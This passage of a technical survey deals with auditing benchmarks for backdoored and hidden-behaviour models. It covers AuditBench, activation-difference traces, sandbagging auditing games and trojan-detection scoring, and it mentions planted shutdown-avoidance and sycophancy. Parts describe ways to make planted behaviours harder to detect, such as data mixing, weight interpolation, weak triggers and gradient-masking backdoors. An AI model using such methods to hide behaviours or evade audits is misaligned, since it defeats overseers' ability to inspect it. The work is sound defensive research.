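Another tool has the model write the user's side of the conversation. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered that the model gave Anthropic's researchers special treatment. With this tool, it discovered this in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model kept writing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested this lead by asking questions as employees of different companies.

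The first version of AuditBench also had an unintended trace. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted and found 2,240 in which the model finished its answer and then made up the user's reply. All but five of these came from models trained with KTO. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and they judged the remaining cases to be false alarms.

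The original check of behaviour strength could not have caught this because it measured only whether the planted behaviour was present. Spot checks on three of the retrained models found milder side effects, such as a model inventing a parameter count for PRISM-4. They also found instruction-following at 95.4% of the original Llama's level.

### Traces on unrelated text

The main objection to such tests is that planting a behaviour makes it too easy to find. Model organisms are usually made by narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the added training data concerns one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 such models, built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents, six had been trained on bad advice, six hid a secret word, and one had acquired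 a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the model's internal states, or activations, at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they then averaged the difference:

δ(j) = average over texts of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

Researchers can interpret δ by translating it into the tokens it most resembles, or by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes. For the cat model, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With a multiple of δ added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about cat coffee. Neither the sample texts nor the request had anything to do with cats.

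They then gave these results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5. A grader with access to the answer scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally required naming the broad subject, such as cake baking, and higher scores required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| δ results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| δ results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
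| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The trace nearly always revealed the topic of the training data, but much less often what the model had learned from it. An auditor who discovers that a model's training data was about cakes still has to find out whether the model now gives false baking advice.

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict all of them a little better by always leaning towards cakes, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the original model's:

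h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned

P is the projection onto the direction of δ, and I is the identity. The replacement made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, the result on ordinary text was unclear because replacing almost any direction disrupted the model.

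The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no such traces. So a tool that succeeds on these 33 models might miss a real hidden behaviour that arose from broad training. This objection is much weaker if the aim is to catch an attacker who also used narrow fine-tuning. The method also needs the original model, as does the weight comparison that helped detectors in TrojAI.

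### Adding ordinary data and changing the recipe

Minder and colleagues tried to remove the trace by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. They kept the 40,000 planted documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Even 4,000 reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000, no agent's average grade was above 2. But the planted false facts also became weaker, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so the trace may have shrunk partly because the facts were planted less firmly.

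In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters. The quirks were false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. To separate the effect of the training method from the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the training until each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. On test prompts, the quirk's frequency in nearly all versions was within six percentage points of that in a reference version. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in only 0.14% of responses on average.

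The main comparison excluded the submarine models trained on documents. A language model could often guess their quirk from ordinary output alone, so success with an internal tool would have been weak evidence that the tool worked. The comparison also excluded one model whose output was incoherent. It kept most of a suite of 61 trained models and 96 others made by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the outputs of a model that already has the quirk.

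Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk steady and found that mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. They searched for it with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier result, but the tools were different, and much of the ordinary data turned out to be duplicated, which may have made it less effective at hiding the quirk.

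The training method mattered far more. These are the average success rates of the activation oracle:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk data built into the original post-training | 10.8% |
| Distillation from all kinds of trained model | 16.3% |
| Distillation from models trained afterwards on preferred and rejected answers | 6.0% |

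A developer could therefore report a success rate of 41% or 6% for the same tool and the same three quirks, depending on the training recipe. Yan and colleagues found something similar when they varied the training of backdoored classifiers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a distilled model is harder to interpret because it learns from another model's normal-sounding answers instead of from oddly written training data.

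However, a low score doesn't make a specimen realistic. The version in the second row, for which Szablewski and colleagues altered part of OLMo's original post-training data, is arguably the most realistic. It most closely resembles a quirk that a model picks up by accident, but making it requires access to the full training pipeline. Their models were small and their quirks harmless, so the percentages may not apply to a large model with a concealed objective.

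Wang and colleagues found that mixing ordinary conversations into the training data can leave a new trace. They planted biases in a medical version of the task, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. After they mixed in chat data, 11.1% of the model's written reasoning came as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model, because the chat data was full of them. Mixing made the reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. The biased models' activations had shown almost no trace before the mixing, so there was little to remove.

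They recommend moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

W stands for the weights. At q = 1 the model keeps the full effect of the training, and at q = 0 it is the original model again. In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but less often than required at q = 0.6. As q decreased, the model's medical accuracy score rose from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 is the original model's level.

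Damage from planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with a tool that translates activations into words. The tool revealed more about the quirk in models whose general knowledge was closer to the original's (a rank correlation of 0.76). But among Wang and colleagues' own models with a gender bias, those with better chat quality revealed less. It is therefore hard to predict whether a badly made model will make an auditing tool look better or worse than it is.

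### Deciding whether a diffuse behaviour is present

For some planted secrets, it is easy to check whether an auditor has found them. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to conceal a secret word, such as "gold", and another to conceal what it knew about the user's gender. In both cases, the auditor's answer is either right or wrong. A backdoor that makes a classifier output a fixed target label is also easy to check, because anyone can add the trigger and see whether the label changes.

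A tendency such as giving harmful advice has no single correct output. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models that were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport and then gave harmful answers on other subjects too. On 168 prompts with eight answers each, 27% to 35% of the answers were harmful. In nine of ten fixed pairs of harmful and harmless answers, training had made the harmful answer relatively more likely. A benchmark that required a 50% rate of harmful answers would reject all three models despite this shift.

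Someone also has to decide which answers count, and that is usually another language model. Suppose the judge catches a share s of the answers that show the behaviour and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. If the true rate is r, the judge reports:

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

If the judge flags 80% of answers that show the behaviour (s) and 5% of those that don't (f), a true rate of 30% appears as 27.5%, which is close enough. A true rate of 2% appears as 6.5%, while a clean model scores 5%. In a test with 50 scenarios, that difference is less than one answer, so the test can't distinguish a behaviour this weak from none. Szablewski and colleagues' judge flagged only 0.02% of answers from models without the quirks, but their quirks were concrete things like submarines. Judging whether an answer is too deferential is presumably harder.

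*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. The method trains a small part of a model on 450 blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it fastest. This worked for four of five planted behaviours, including sycophancy and avoiding shutdown, but not for laziness, in which the model completes only some of the items in a task. All five models struggled to learn laziness, including the one that was supposed to have it already. The method may be unsuited to laziness, the behaviour may have been planted too weakly, or the judge's rubric may not have captured it well.

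Many planted behaviours also appear only in some contexts, so the builder has to show that they are absent elsewhere. Wang and colleagues wrote pairs of test cases that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant characteristic. They kept the 163 models that chose the biased answer often enough when the patient had the characteristic and rarely enough when the patient did not. Without the second set of cases, a model that recommended a low dose for every patient would have looked biased against Asian patients.

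Such a comparison requires the builder to control the context. One model is meant to output a marker when it believes it is being evaluated. Nobody can set that belief directly, so the researchers used benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and a public collection of user conversations as examples of normal use. They acknowledge that many of the conversations look like attempts to break a model's safeguards, which may resemble an evaluation. If the marker appears in one of those conversations, the planting may have failed, or the model may have applied its rule correctly to a misleading example.

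Builders can sometimes check clearly for a hidden behaviour even when it shows up only as poor performance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests of ability. A low score alone could mean that training had destroyed the ability, so they required each model to do better when given a password. The improvement had to be at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, and statistically significant on 100 questions.

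They used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changes. If the password corrects 10 wrong answers and makes no right answers wrong, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. If it corrects 20 and makes 10 right answers wrong, the improvement is still 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the model would fail the requirement.

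The auditors didn't have the password. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the underperforming ones. The game also included benign models, which the builders could design to look suspicious, so an auditor who accused every model would have done badly.

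## How invalid entries change a detection score

A benchmark entry is mislabeled if it lists an inert insertion as a trojan or a model with a working trigger as clean. Machine-learning researchers have long studied wrong labels, mostly to train classifiers despite them. Some of their results also show how much mislabeled entries change a detector's score.

### ROC-AUC when some labels are wrong

Let A be the ROC-AUC that a detector would get if every label were right. Let u be the share of labelled trojans that are inert, and v the share of labelled clean specimens that behave like trojans. Assume for now that inert insertions leave no trace, so the detector scores them like clean specimens, and that it scores trojan-like clean specimens like working trojans.

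The ROC-AUC compares random pairs of one labelled trojan and one labelled clean specimen. There are four kinds of pair:

| Labelled trojaned | Labelled clean | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Clean | (1 − u)(1 − v) | A |
| Working | Trojan-like | (1 − u)v | 0.5 |
| Inert | Clean | u(1 − v) | 0.5 |
| Inert | Trojan-like | uv | 1 − A |

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the results gives:

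observed ROC-AUC = A(1 − u − v) + (u + v)/2 = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − u − v)

Suppose A is 0.95 and 30% of the labelled trojans are inert. The detector will score 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.7, or 0.815. If 10% of the labelled clean specimens also behave like trojans, it will score 0.77. Even a perfect detector would average 0.85 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the same formula. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive an equivalent one as a special case of a more general result. Both papers are mainly about training, where the formula is useful because whatever maximises the ROC-AUC on the wrong labels also maximises it on the right ones. Wrong labels still cause problems in testing. *Classification with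 Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives an example with nuclear particles, in which many of a classifier's apparent mistakes on the test data are correct answers checked against wrong labels.

As long as u + v is below 1, the formula keeps the detectors in the same order but brings their scores closer together. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, two detectors with true values of 0.95 and 0.90 would score 0.77 and 0.74. Random variation doesn't shrink with the gap between them, so telling them apart with the same confidence would take roughly 2.8 times as many specimens.

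Adding more specimens of the same quality would not restore the scores. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also finds that random label errors bias an estimate of the ROC-AUC. If each label had an independent error rate below one half, a builder could reduce the errors by labeling every specimen several times and taking the majority label. But the label of an inert insertion usually comes from the record of how it was made, so checking that record again produces the same wrong label.

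Someone who knows u and v can work backwards to the true value:

A = 0.5 + (observed − 0.5) / (1 − u − v)

Menon and colleagues point out that u and v can't be worked out from the mislabelled data without further assumptions, so in practice somebody has to test the specimens. The formula can also give an impossible result. If u is 0.3, v is 0 and a detector scores 0.90, the true ROC-AUC comes out as 1.07. In that case, either the detector scored well by chance, the estimate of u is too high, or the detector gives inert insertions higher scores than clean specimens.

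The last possibility can occur even if the insertion leaves no trace. If planting fails more often in hosts that tend to get high scores anyway, the inert entries won't score like typical clean ones. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study label errors that depend on the specimen. They prove that, for a broad class of these errors, a method that learns the best ranking from the corrupted labels also learns the best ranking for the correct ones. The result requires plenty of data, and it doesn't correct a particular detector's score.

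How much invalid entries change a score also depends on the measure. In TrojAI's first test set, two of the 100 models had a poisoned label but no trigger, so u was probably 0.04 and a perfect detector would have averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98. But the program was then using cross-entropy, where lower is better. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 99% for every model, including the two with wrong labels, would have averaged about 0.10 instead of 0.01, with nearly all of that loss coming from those two. If it had given them a trojan probability of exactly zero, its loss would have been infinite. Reese and colleagues report that teams soon learned to clip their probabilities to avoid harsh penalties.

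### Recall and false alarms

Recall is simpler because it doesn't involve pairs. Let R be the detector's recall on working trojans and F its false-positive rate on clean specimens. A share 1 − u of the labelled trojans work, and the detector flags them at rate R. The rest look clean, so it flags them at rate F:

observed recall = (1 − u)R + uF

Similarly, the observed false-positive rate is (1 − v)F + vR. If R is 90%, F is 10%, u is 0.3 and v is 0.1, the observed recall is 66% and the observed false-positive rate is 18%, so the detector appears to miss 34% of the trojans when it actually misses 10%.

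These equations can also be solved for the true rates, as Menon and colleagues do in matrix form. For recall, the solution is:

R = [(1 − v) × observed recall − u × observed false-positive rate] / (1 − u − v)

With the numbers above, this is (0.9 × 0.66 − 0.3 × 0.18) / 0.6, which gives back 90%.

By the rough estimate from Krieg's audit, 23 of 82 Trust-Hub designs change what the hardware does after synthesis. A detector that flagged all 23 and nothing else would have a recall of 28% on the synthesized circuits. Counting the 16 AES designs that may also have an active payload would raise this to 48%. If a method's reported recall on such circuits is close to 100%, and it doesn't also flag nearly every clean circuit, it must be detecting something other than behaviour. Its developers may have intended this if the method looks for suspicious gates, but its recall then measures how well it finds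 added gates.

### When inert entries raise the score

Now suppose the inert insertions do leave a trace. Let B be the detector's ROC-AUC for telling inert insertions from clean specimens, and assume that the clean labels are right. Every labelled trojan faces the same clean specimens, so the overall score is a weighted mean:

observed ROC-AUC = (1 − u)A + uB

If B is 0.5, this is the earlier formula with v = 0. If B is higher than A, inert entries raise the score. For example, a detector may score 0.70 on working trojans and 0.99 on inert ones because the failed insertions left an obvious mark. If half the labelled trojans are inert, it will score 0.845 overall.

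Inert trojans can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector responds only to behaviour and scores 0.90 on working trojans and 0.50 on inert ones. On the same benchmark it will score 0.70, below the first detector, although it is much better at finding working trojans. With these numbers, the first detector scores higher once more than about 29% of the labelled trojans are inert.

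In a small real example, Lelle's three inert LoRA adapters all had higher weight statistics than the four clean adapters, so B was 1 on those 12 pairs. Any detector that uses only weights could have this problem. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one that applies logistic regression to a model's weights. It can learn to tell working trojans from inert ones only if the weights reveal the difference.

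A combined score of 0.845 could come from many pairs of A and B. Researchers who know which entries in a benchmark are inert can report A and B separately.

### How many tests are 28 near-copies worth?

Near-copies make a score less certain than the number of entries suggests. Suppose a benchmark has n entries in groups of m near-copies. The detector's result on each entry is a hit or a miss, with variance σ², and r is the correlation between two results in the same group. The variance of a group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

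mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

For m independent entries, it would be mσ². The n entries therefore give an average about as precise as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

For 28 variants of one circuit with a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 28 / (1 + 27 × 0.8), or about 1.2, and a 29th variant would barely increase it.

Krieg's table contains 28 AES designs, but the correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. It describes the detector's results, not how similar the circuits look. It would therefore be high for a method that follows the leaked key to an output, but could be lower for one that looks for triggers.

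Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for tests of language models, which doesn't require groups of equal size. It adds up the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of results in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) × sum over such pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the standard error, sᵢ is the result on entry i and s̄ is the average. The sum counts each pair in both orders. Miller applied the formula to results on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. The formula for equal groups then gives a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. Developers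 still seldom make this correction. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for it, most papers report scores without error bars.

Unequal groups can reduce precision even more. In the earlier benchmark of forty entries, thirty are variants of one comparator and ten are trojans of different designs. If the correlation among the variants is 0.8 and the other ten are independent, the average over all forty is only as precise as one over about 2.2 independent entries. The ten different trojans alone would count as ten independent entries, so adding the thirty variants makes the overall recall less informative, because three quarters of it then depends on how the detector handles one design. If the builder averages the thirty results and counts them as a single entry, the benchmark is equivalent to about 11 independent entries.

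### A perfect score on 12 models

Four detectors in TrojAI's April 2024 round scored every trojaned model above every clean one in a test set of 12 models. If six of the models were trojaned, only one of the 924 possible choices for the top six is right, so the perfect scores are good evidence that the detectors weren't guessing.

These perfect scores are much weaker evidence that the detectors are nearly perfect. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and trojaned models follow two bell curves of equal width. It will rank six clean and six trojaned models perfectly about 22% of the time if its true ROC-AUC is 0.90, and about 6% of the time if it is 0.80. A developer who submits several versions and reports the best one is more likely to get a perfect score. If three versions each had a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 and made independent errors, at least one would score perfectly about half the time.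 Versions of one detector probably make similar mistakes, however.

If the threshold is fixed in advance, a detector that finds only 61% of trojans has about a 5% chance of catching all six trojaned models. By the same calculation, raising no false alarms on six clean models doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of 39%. On a test set with 144 trojaned models, as in a round of 288 models, detecting every one would rule out a recall below about 98% with 95% confidence.

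The usual standard error formula for right-or-wrong results, √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), doesn't help here because it gives zero when every answer is right. Miller recommends such formulas for tests with many questions, and 12 is too few. *Distribution-free confidence bounds for ROC curves* (1991) warned that estimates from small samples may mislead, and Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, argue that a properly reported ROC-AUC needs a confidence interval.

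These calculations also treat the models as independent. If the six trojans came from similar training recipes and the detector's results on them had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide less information than two independent tests. A perfect score also doesn't prove that every planted trojan worked. If one of the six were inert and left no trace, a detector that ranked the other five above the six clean models would still have a one in seven chance of ranking the inert one above them too.

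### Scores for strong triggers only

A benchmark can exclude inert insertions by requiring a minimum attack success rate (ASR), as TrojAI did. But a threshold of 95% also removes backdoors that work half the time, so the resulting score applies only to strong triggers.

Suppose someone plants 100 backdoors. Sixty have an ASR above 95%, another 20 work only some of the time, and the last 20 are inert. A detector's ROC-AUC is 0.95 on the strong triggers, 0.75 on the weak ones and 0.50 on the inert ones. Its overall score depends on which entries the benchmark keeps:

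| Entries kept | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Strong triggers only | 0.95 |
| All working triggers | 0.90 |
| Everything planted | 0.82 |

All three numbers are correct for the entries they were computed from, but a developer who reports 0.95 as the detector's general ability to find backdoors assumes that attackers would produce only strong ones. Weak triggers made little difference in one TrojAI round, but in another they lowered one detector's score from perfect to about chance. If half of an attacker's backdoors were that weak, that detector would score about 0.75 overall.

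An attacker may have good reasons to accept a weaker trigger. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), which describes the program's tool for planting trojans, calls a classifier successfully trojaned if it works normally on ordinary inputs and the trigger succeeds at a rate "defined by the attacker". The attacker could therefore set the minimum at 30%. Yan and colleagues argue that benchmark builders use default settings that make triggers effective and training efficient. An attacker has to train the model only once, needs the trigger to work just well enough, and cares more about avoiding detection.

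A lower threshold would include triggers that may be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors, such as one that works 5% of the time, and a threshold of zero would include all the inert insertions again. Instead of choosing a single threshold, a benchmark could give separate scores for several ranges of ASR, provided each range has enough models.

### Does flagging an inert insertion count as a success?

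Flagging an inert insertion is a correct detection if the detector is supposed to find tampering, but a false alarm if it is supposed to find harmful behaviour. The definitions that TrojAI used favour the second reading. Reese and colleagues define a trojan by what it makes a network do when the trigger appears, and the software framework's criteria also require a trigger that works, so an inert insertion isn't a trojan by either definition.

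But a buyer may want to know about a failed attempt. Someone who finds the battery-draining payload of AES-T500 in a supplier's code has discovered sabotage, even though synthesis would delete the payload. Insertions that seem inert also call for caution, because the trigger may work under conditions nobody tried unless a tester has proved that it can never fire.

The choice can change a detector's results considerably. Suppose a benchmark has 60 working trojans, 40 inert insertions and 100 clean specimens, and a detector flags 50, 36 and 5 of them:

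| What the detector should find | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 86% | 5% |
| Harmful behaviour | 83% | 29% |
| Harmful behaviour, with inert insertions left out | 83% | 5% |

Counting the inert insertions as clean makes the false-positive rate almost six times as high but hardly changes recall. A paper that reported only recall would show almost none of this difference.

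A claim that a detector finds tampering also requires testing it on clean specimens with harmless modifications, like TrojAI's fine-tuned models. If a detector separates models with inert insertions from untouched models with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but from harmlessly fine-tuned models with a ROC-AUC of only 0.5, it detects fine-tuning, and its flags on the inert insertions shouldn't count as successes.

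A score meant to support a claim about harmful behaviour should probably exclude inert insertions, with the rate at which the detector flags them reported separately. Counting them as clean specimens would make the false-positive rate depend on how often the benchmark's builders failed to make a working trojan. An attacker who controls the finished model can test the trigger before releasing it, so failed insertions should be rarer in such attacks than in an unchecked benchmark. An attacker who poisons public data and waits for someone else to train on it can't test the finished model before release, and many of those attempts may fail. Too few attacks have been confirmed to say which situation is more common, so the right weight for inert insertions in a single combined score is unknown.

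## How to test that a planted defect works

Correcting a detection score for inert insertions requires knowing how many there are. One successful input shows that a planting had some effect, but not how often the trigger works, what else sets it off, or whether a detector responds to the defect or only to a trace of the planting. Six checks cover these questions in both fields, with different tools:

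| Check | Circuits | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger can occur | Find an input sequence that starts from reset and fires it | Write triggered inputs that an attacker could really supply |
| The payload follows and is visible | Compare outputs with the host's on the same inputs | Measure the ASR, and run the host on the same inputs |
| Nothing changes without the trigger | Prove that the specimen and host are equivalent when the trigger is absent | Measure accuracy and the payload rate on ordinary inputs |
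| Near-miss triggers do nothing | Change one bit, or the order of a sequence | Change one word, or put the trigger on the wrong class |
| The defect survives later processing | Repeat the tests after synthesis | Repeat them after fine-tuning, compression or quantization |
| A detector flags control insertions less often | Build the same gates with a dead trigger | Repeat the training without linking trigger and payload |

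Saravanan and colleagues apply the first three checks to their cell-embedded trojans, and Krieg's guidelines include the fifth. None of the benchmarks described so far reports all six.

The second and third checks belong together. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, defines a successful planting by two error rates:

- ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload fails to appear.
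- ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it appears anyway.

The attack success rate (ASR) is 1 − ε₁, so it doesn't measure ε₀. As Kaneko points out, a model that gives the attacker's output on every input has a perfect ASR but no trigger.

To run the fourth check on the comparator that waits for one 128-bit block, the builder can flip each bit of that block in turn. None of the 128 altered blocks should release the key. If the trigger is a sequence of four blocks, the builder can try them in the wrong order and with one missing. A circuit that fires on any of these inputs doesn't match its description. A language model may respond partly to phrases that resemble its trigger. That doesn't make the entry invalid, but trigger inversion can use these partial responses to search for the trigger, so the builder should measure them.

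### How many trials an ASR needs

Suppose a builder runs 100 triggered prompts and the payload appears 98 times. The true rate could be lower than 98%, because the builder may have been lucky with the prompts. The two-sided 95% confidence interval starts at about 0.93, so the result doesn't establish an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.95. A one-sided limit is more suitable, because the only concern is whether the trigger is less reliable than claimed, but that limit is about 0.94, which is still below 0.95.

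The calculation is easier when no trial fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. At a rate of 0.95, the probability of 59 straight successes is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048, and at any lower rate it is smaller still. So 59 successes in 59 trials establish a rate above 0.95 with 95% confidence (one-sided). Fifty-eight in 58 are not quite enough, because their probability at a rate of 0.95 is 0.051.

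If there are k failures in n trials, the builder adds up the chances of k or fewer failures at a true rate of 0.95 and requires the total to be at most 0.05:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. The builder needs 93 trials if one fails and 124 if two fail.

Small tests also reject many good triggers. A trigger with a true success rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of 59 successes in a row. A test with 300 trials that allows up to 8 failures would accept that trigger about 85% of the time, and would accept one with a true success rate of 95% less than 5% of the time. The builder has to fix the number of trials in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the trigger passes will accept too many weak triggers.

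Chance also matters when a builder screens many specimens. Out of 100 backdoors with a true ASR of 94%, two or three would succeed in all 59 trials by luck and be recorded as having an ASR of 100%. Retesting the accepted ones on new inputs gives a more accurate estimate.

These calculations treat the trials as independent. A hundred prompts written from ten templates count as fewer than a hundred independent trials, for the same reason that near-copies add little to a benchmark.

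The test should also set a limit on how often the payload appears without the trigger. If the payload never appears on 299 ordinary inputs, its rate on such inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Why circuits allow proof

For a circuit, a builder can often replace these samples with a proof. Let T be the documented trigger condition, and let D mean that the specimen's output differs from the host's in the way the payload should cause. For a payload that always changes an output, a SAT solver can answer three questions:

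1. Can T and D both be true? A solution is an input that fires the trojan and shows its effect.
2. Can T be true and D false? If not, the payload follows every time, so the ASR is exactly 100%.
3. Can T be false while the outputs differ in any way? If not, the specimen behaves like its host whenever the trigger is absent, and that includes every near miss.

For the working version of the four-gate circuit described earlier, only the first question has a solution. With the dead trigger, none of the three would have one.

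If the trigger requires a sequence and the solver finds no way to activate the trojan within 50 clock cycles, the trojan could still fire on the 51st, unless a model checker can rule that out. If the solver times out, the builder should record the result as unknown, not as a pass.

The same approach is impractical for a large neural network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, and each requires billions of multiplications. The trigger also has no wire of its own, because training determined how the weights respond to the phrase the builder chose. For many payloads, such as harmful advice, nobody can write D as a formula. The builder therefore has to test a sample, and the resulting ASR applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

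### What software-bug benchmarks do

Software engineers have the same problem when they compare fuzzers, programs that try to crash a target by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Three of their benchmarks check planted bugs in different ways.

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues) plants bugs that closely resemble backdoors. The tool looks for bytes of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It adds code that compares four of these bytes with a fixed value and, if they match, makes the program access memory it shouldn't. Because the tool sets the value, it can also generate the input that triggers the bug.

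"LAVA: Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition" tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, using both the original input and the input with the trigger. The share that caused the intended crash ranged from 9.6% in the command shell bash to 53.2% in readelf, which displays the contents of program files. None caused a crash on the original input. Across the four programs, 2,384 of the 8,000 candidates worked, so about 70% of the bugs in a benchmark built without this test would not have worked.

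To make planted bugs more realistic, *FixReverter* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) searches a program for code that looks like a past security fix and removes it. An analysis of the code checks whether the removal might cause a crash, but can't prove that it will. Zhang and colleagues injected 7,910 bugs into ten programs and ran five fuzzers on them. Together, the fuzzers reached 1,927 of the bugs and triggered 638, and 219 caused a crash on their own. Zhang and colleagues don't know how many of the others could ever cause one.

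Researchers can still use a fuzzing benchmark that includes planted bugs that may not work to compare fuzzers by the number of bugs found, because a fuzzer gets no credit for a bug that never does anything. A trojan detector can get credit for flagging a trojan that doesn't work, so doubtful entries do more harm in trojan benchmarks.

The third benchmark, *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020), puts real bugs back into current versions of the programs that once had them. It distinguishes between reaching a bug (the faulty line runs), triggering it (the conditions for the fault hold) and detecting it (the fuzzer reports the fault). For example, if a line divides c by a × b, every input that gets to that line reaches the bug, but only an input that makes a or b zero triggers it. A fuzzer can trigger a bug without detecting it because some faults don't cause an immediate crash.

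The distinction between triggered and detected applies well to circuits. A simulation can show the trigger wire at 1 while every output stays the same, which means the defect was triggered but not detected. A neural network usually has no separate trigger signal to watch, so the payload is the only evidence that the trigger fired. "Reached" is less useful in both fields, because every input passes through a network's weights and a chip's gates are always present. The nearest equivalent in a circuit is a partly satisfied trigger, such as three of the four flags in AES-T800.

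Planted bugs can also interfere with one another. Zhang and colleagues found 221 further causes of crashes that needed a combination of bugs. Magma's software stops recording after the first triggered bug, because the program's later behaviour is unreliable. For the same reason, the builder of a model with several trojans should test each trigger in the finished model as well as right after planting it.

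### Defects that stop working later

A planted bug may stop working when the program around it changes. In *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities for which they could find a public triggering input. They first confirmed that each input triggered the bug in the vulnerable version of the program but not in the fixed one, much as a trojan's builder would compare the trojaned version with the clean original.

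They then put the vulnerable code back into the latest versions. The input still worked for 17 of the 32. They got nine more to work by undoing other changes to the program, and failed with the remaining six. In roughly half of the cases, the change responsible was a better check or better processing of the input. The failures don't prove that those bugs can no longer be triggered, because a different input might still work.

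Fine-tuning, compression and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) all change a trojaned model, so the builder can repeat the ASR test on each processed copy to check whether the trigger still works. If the trigger fails only after quantization, the benchmark entry is still valid for a detector that receives the original file, but it becomes invalid if the benchmark distributes the quantized copy labeled as trojaned.

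An attacker can make a backdoor survive some of this processing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has a zero gradient for every training objective. Fine-tuning, which usually relies on gradient descent, then leaves the whole network unchanged, including the backdoor. The rebuilt network is larger by at most a constant factor. A buyer who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that it never learned. The theorem doesn't cover quantization, and an ordinary poisoned model has no such protection, so builders still have to test whether their backdoors survive.

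### Control insertions

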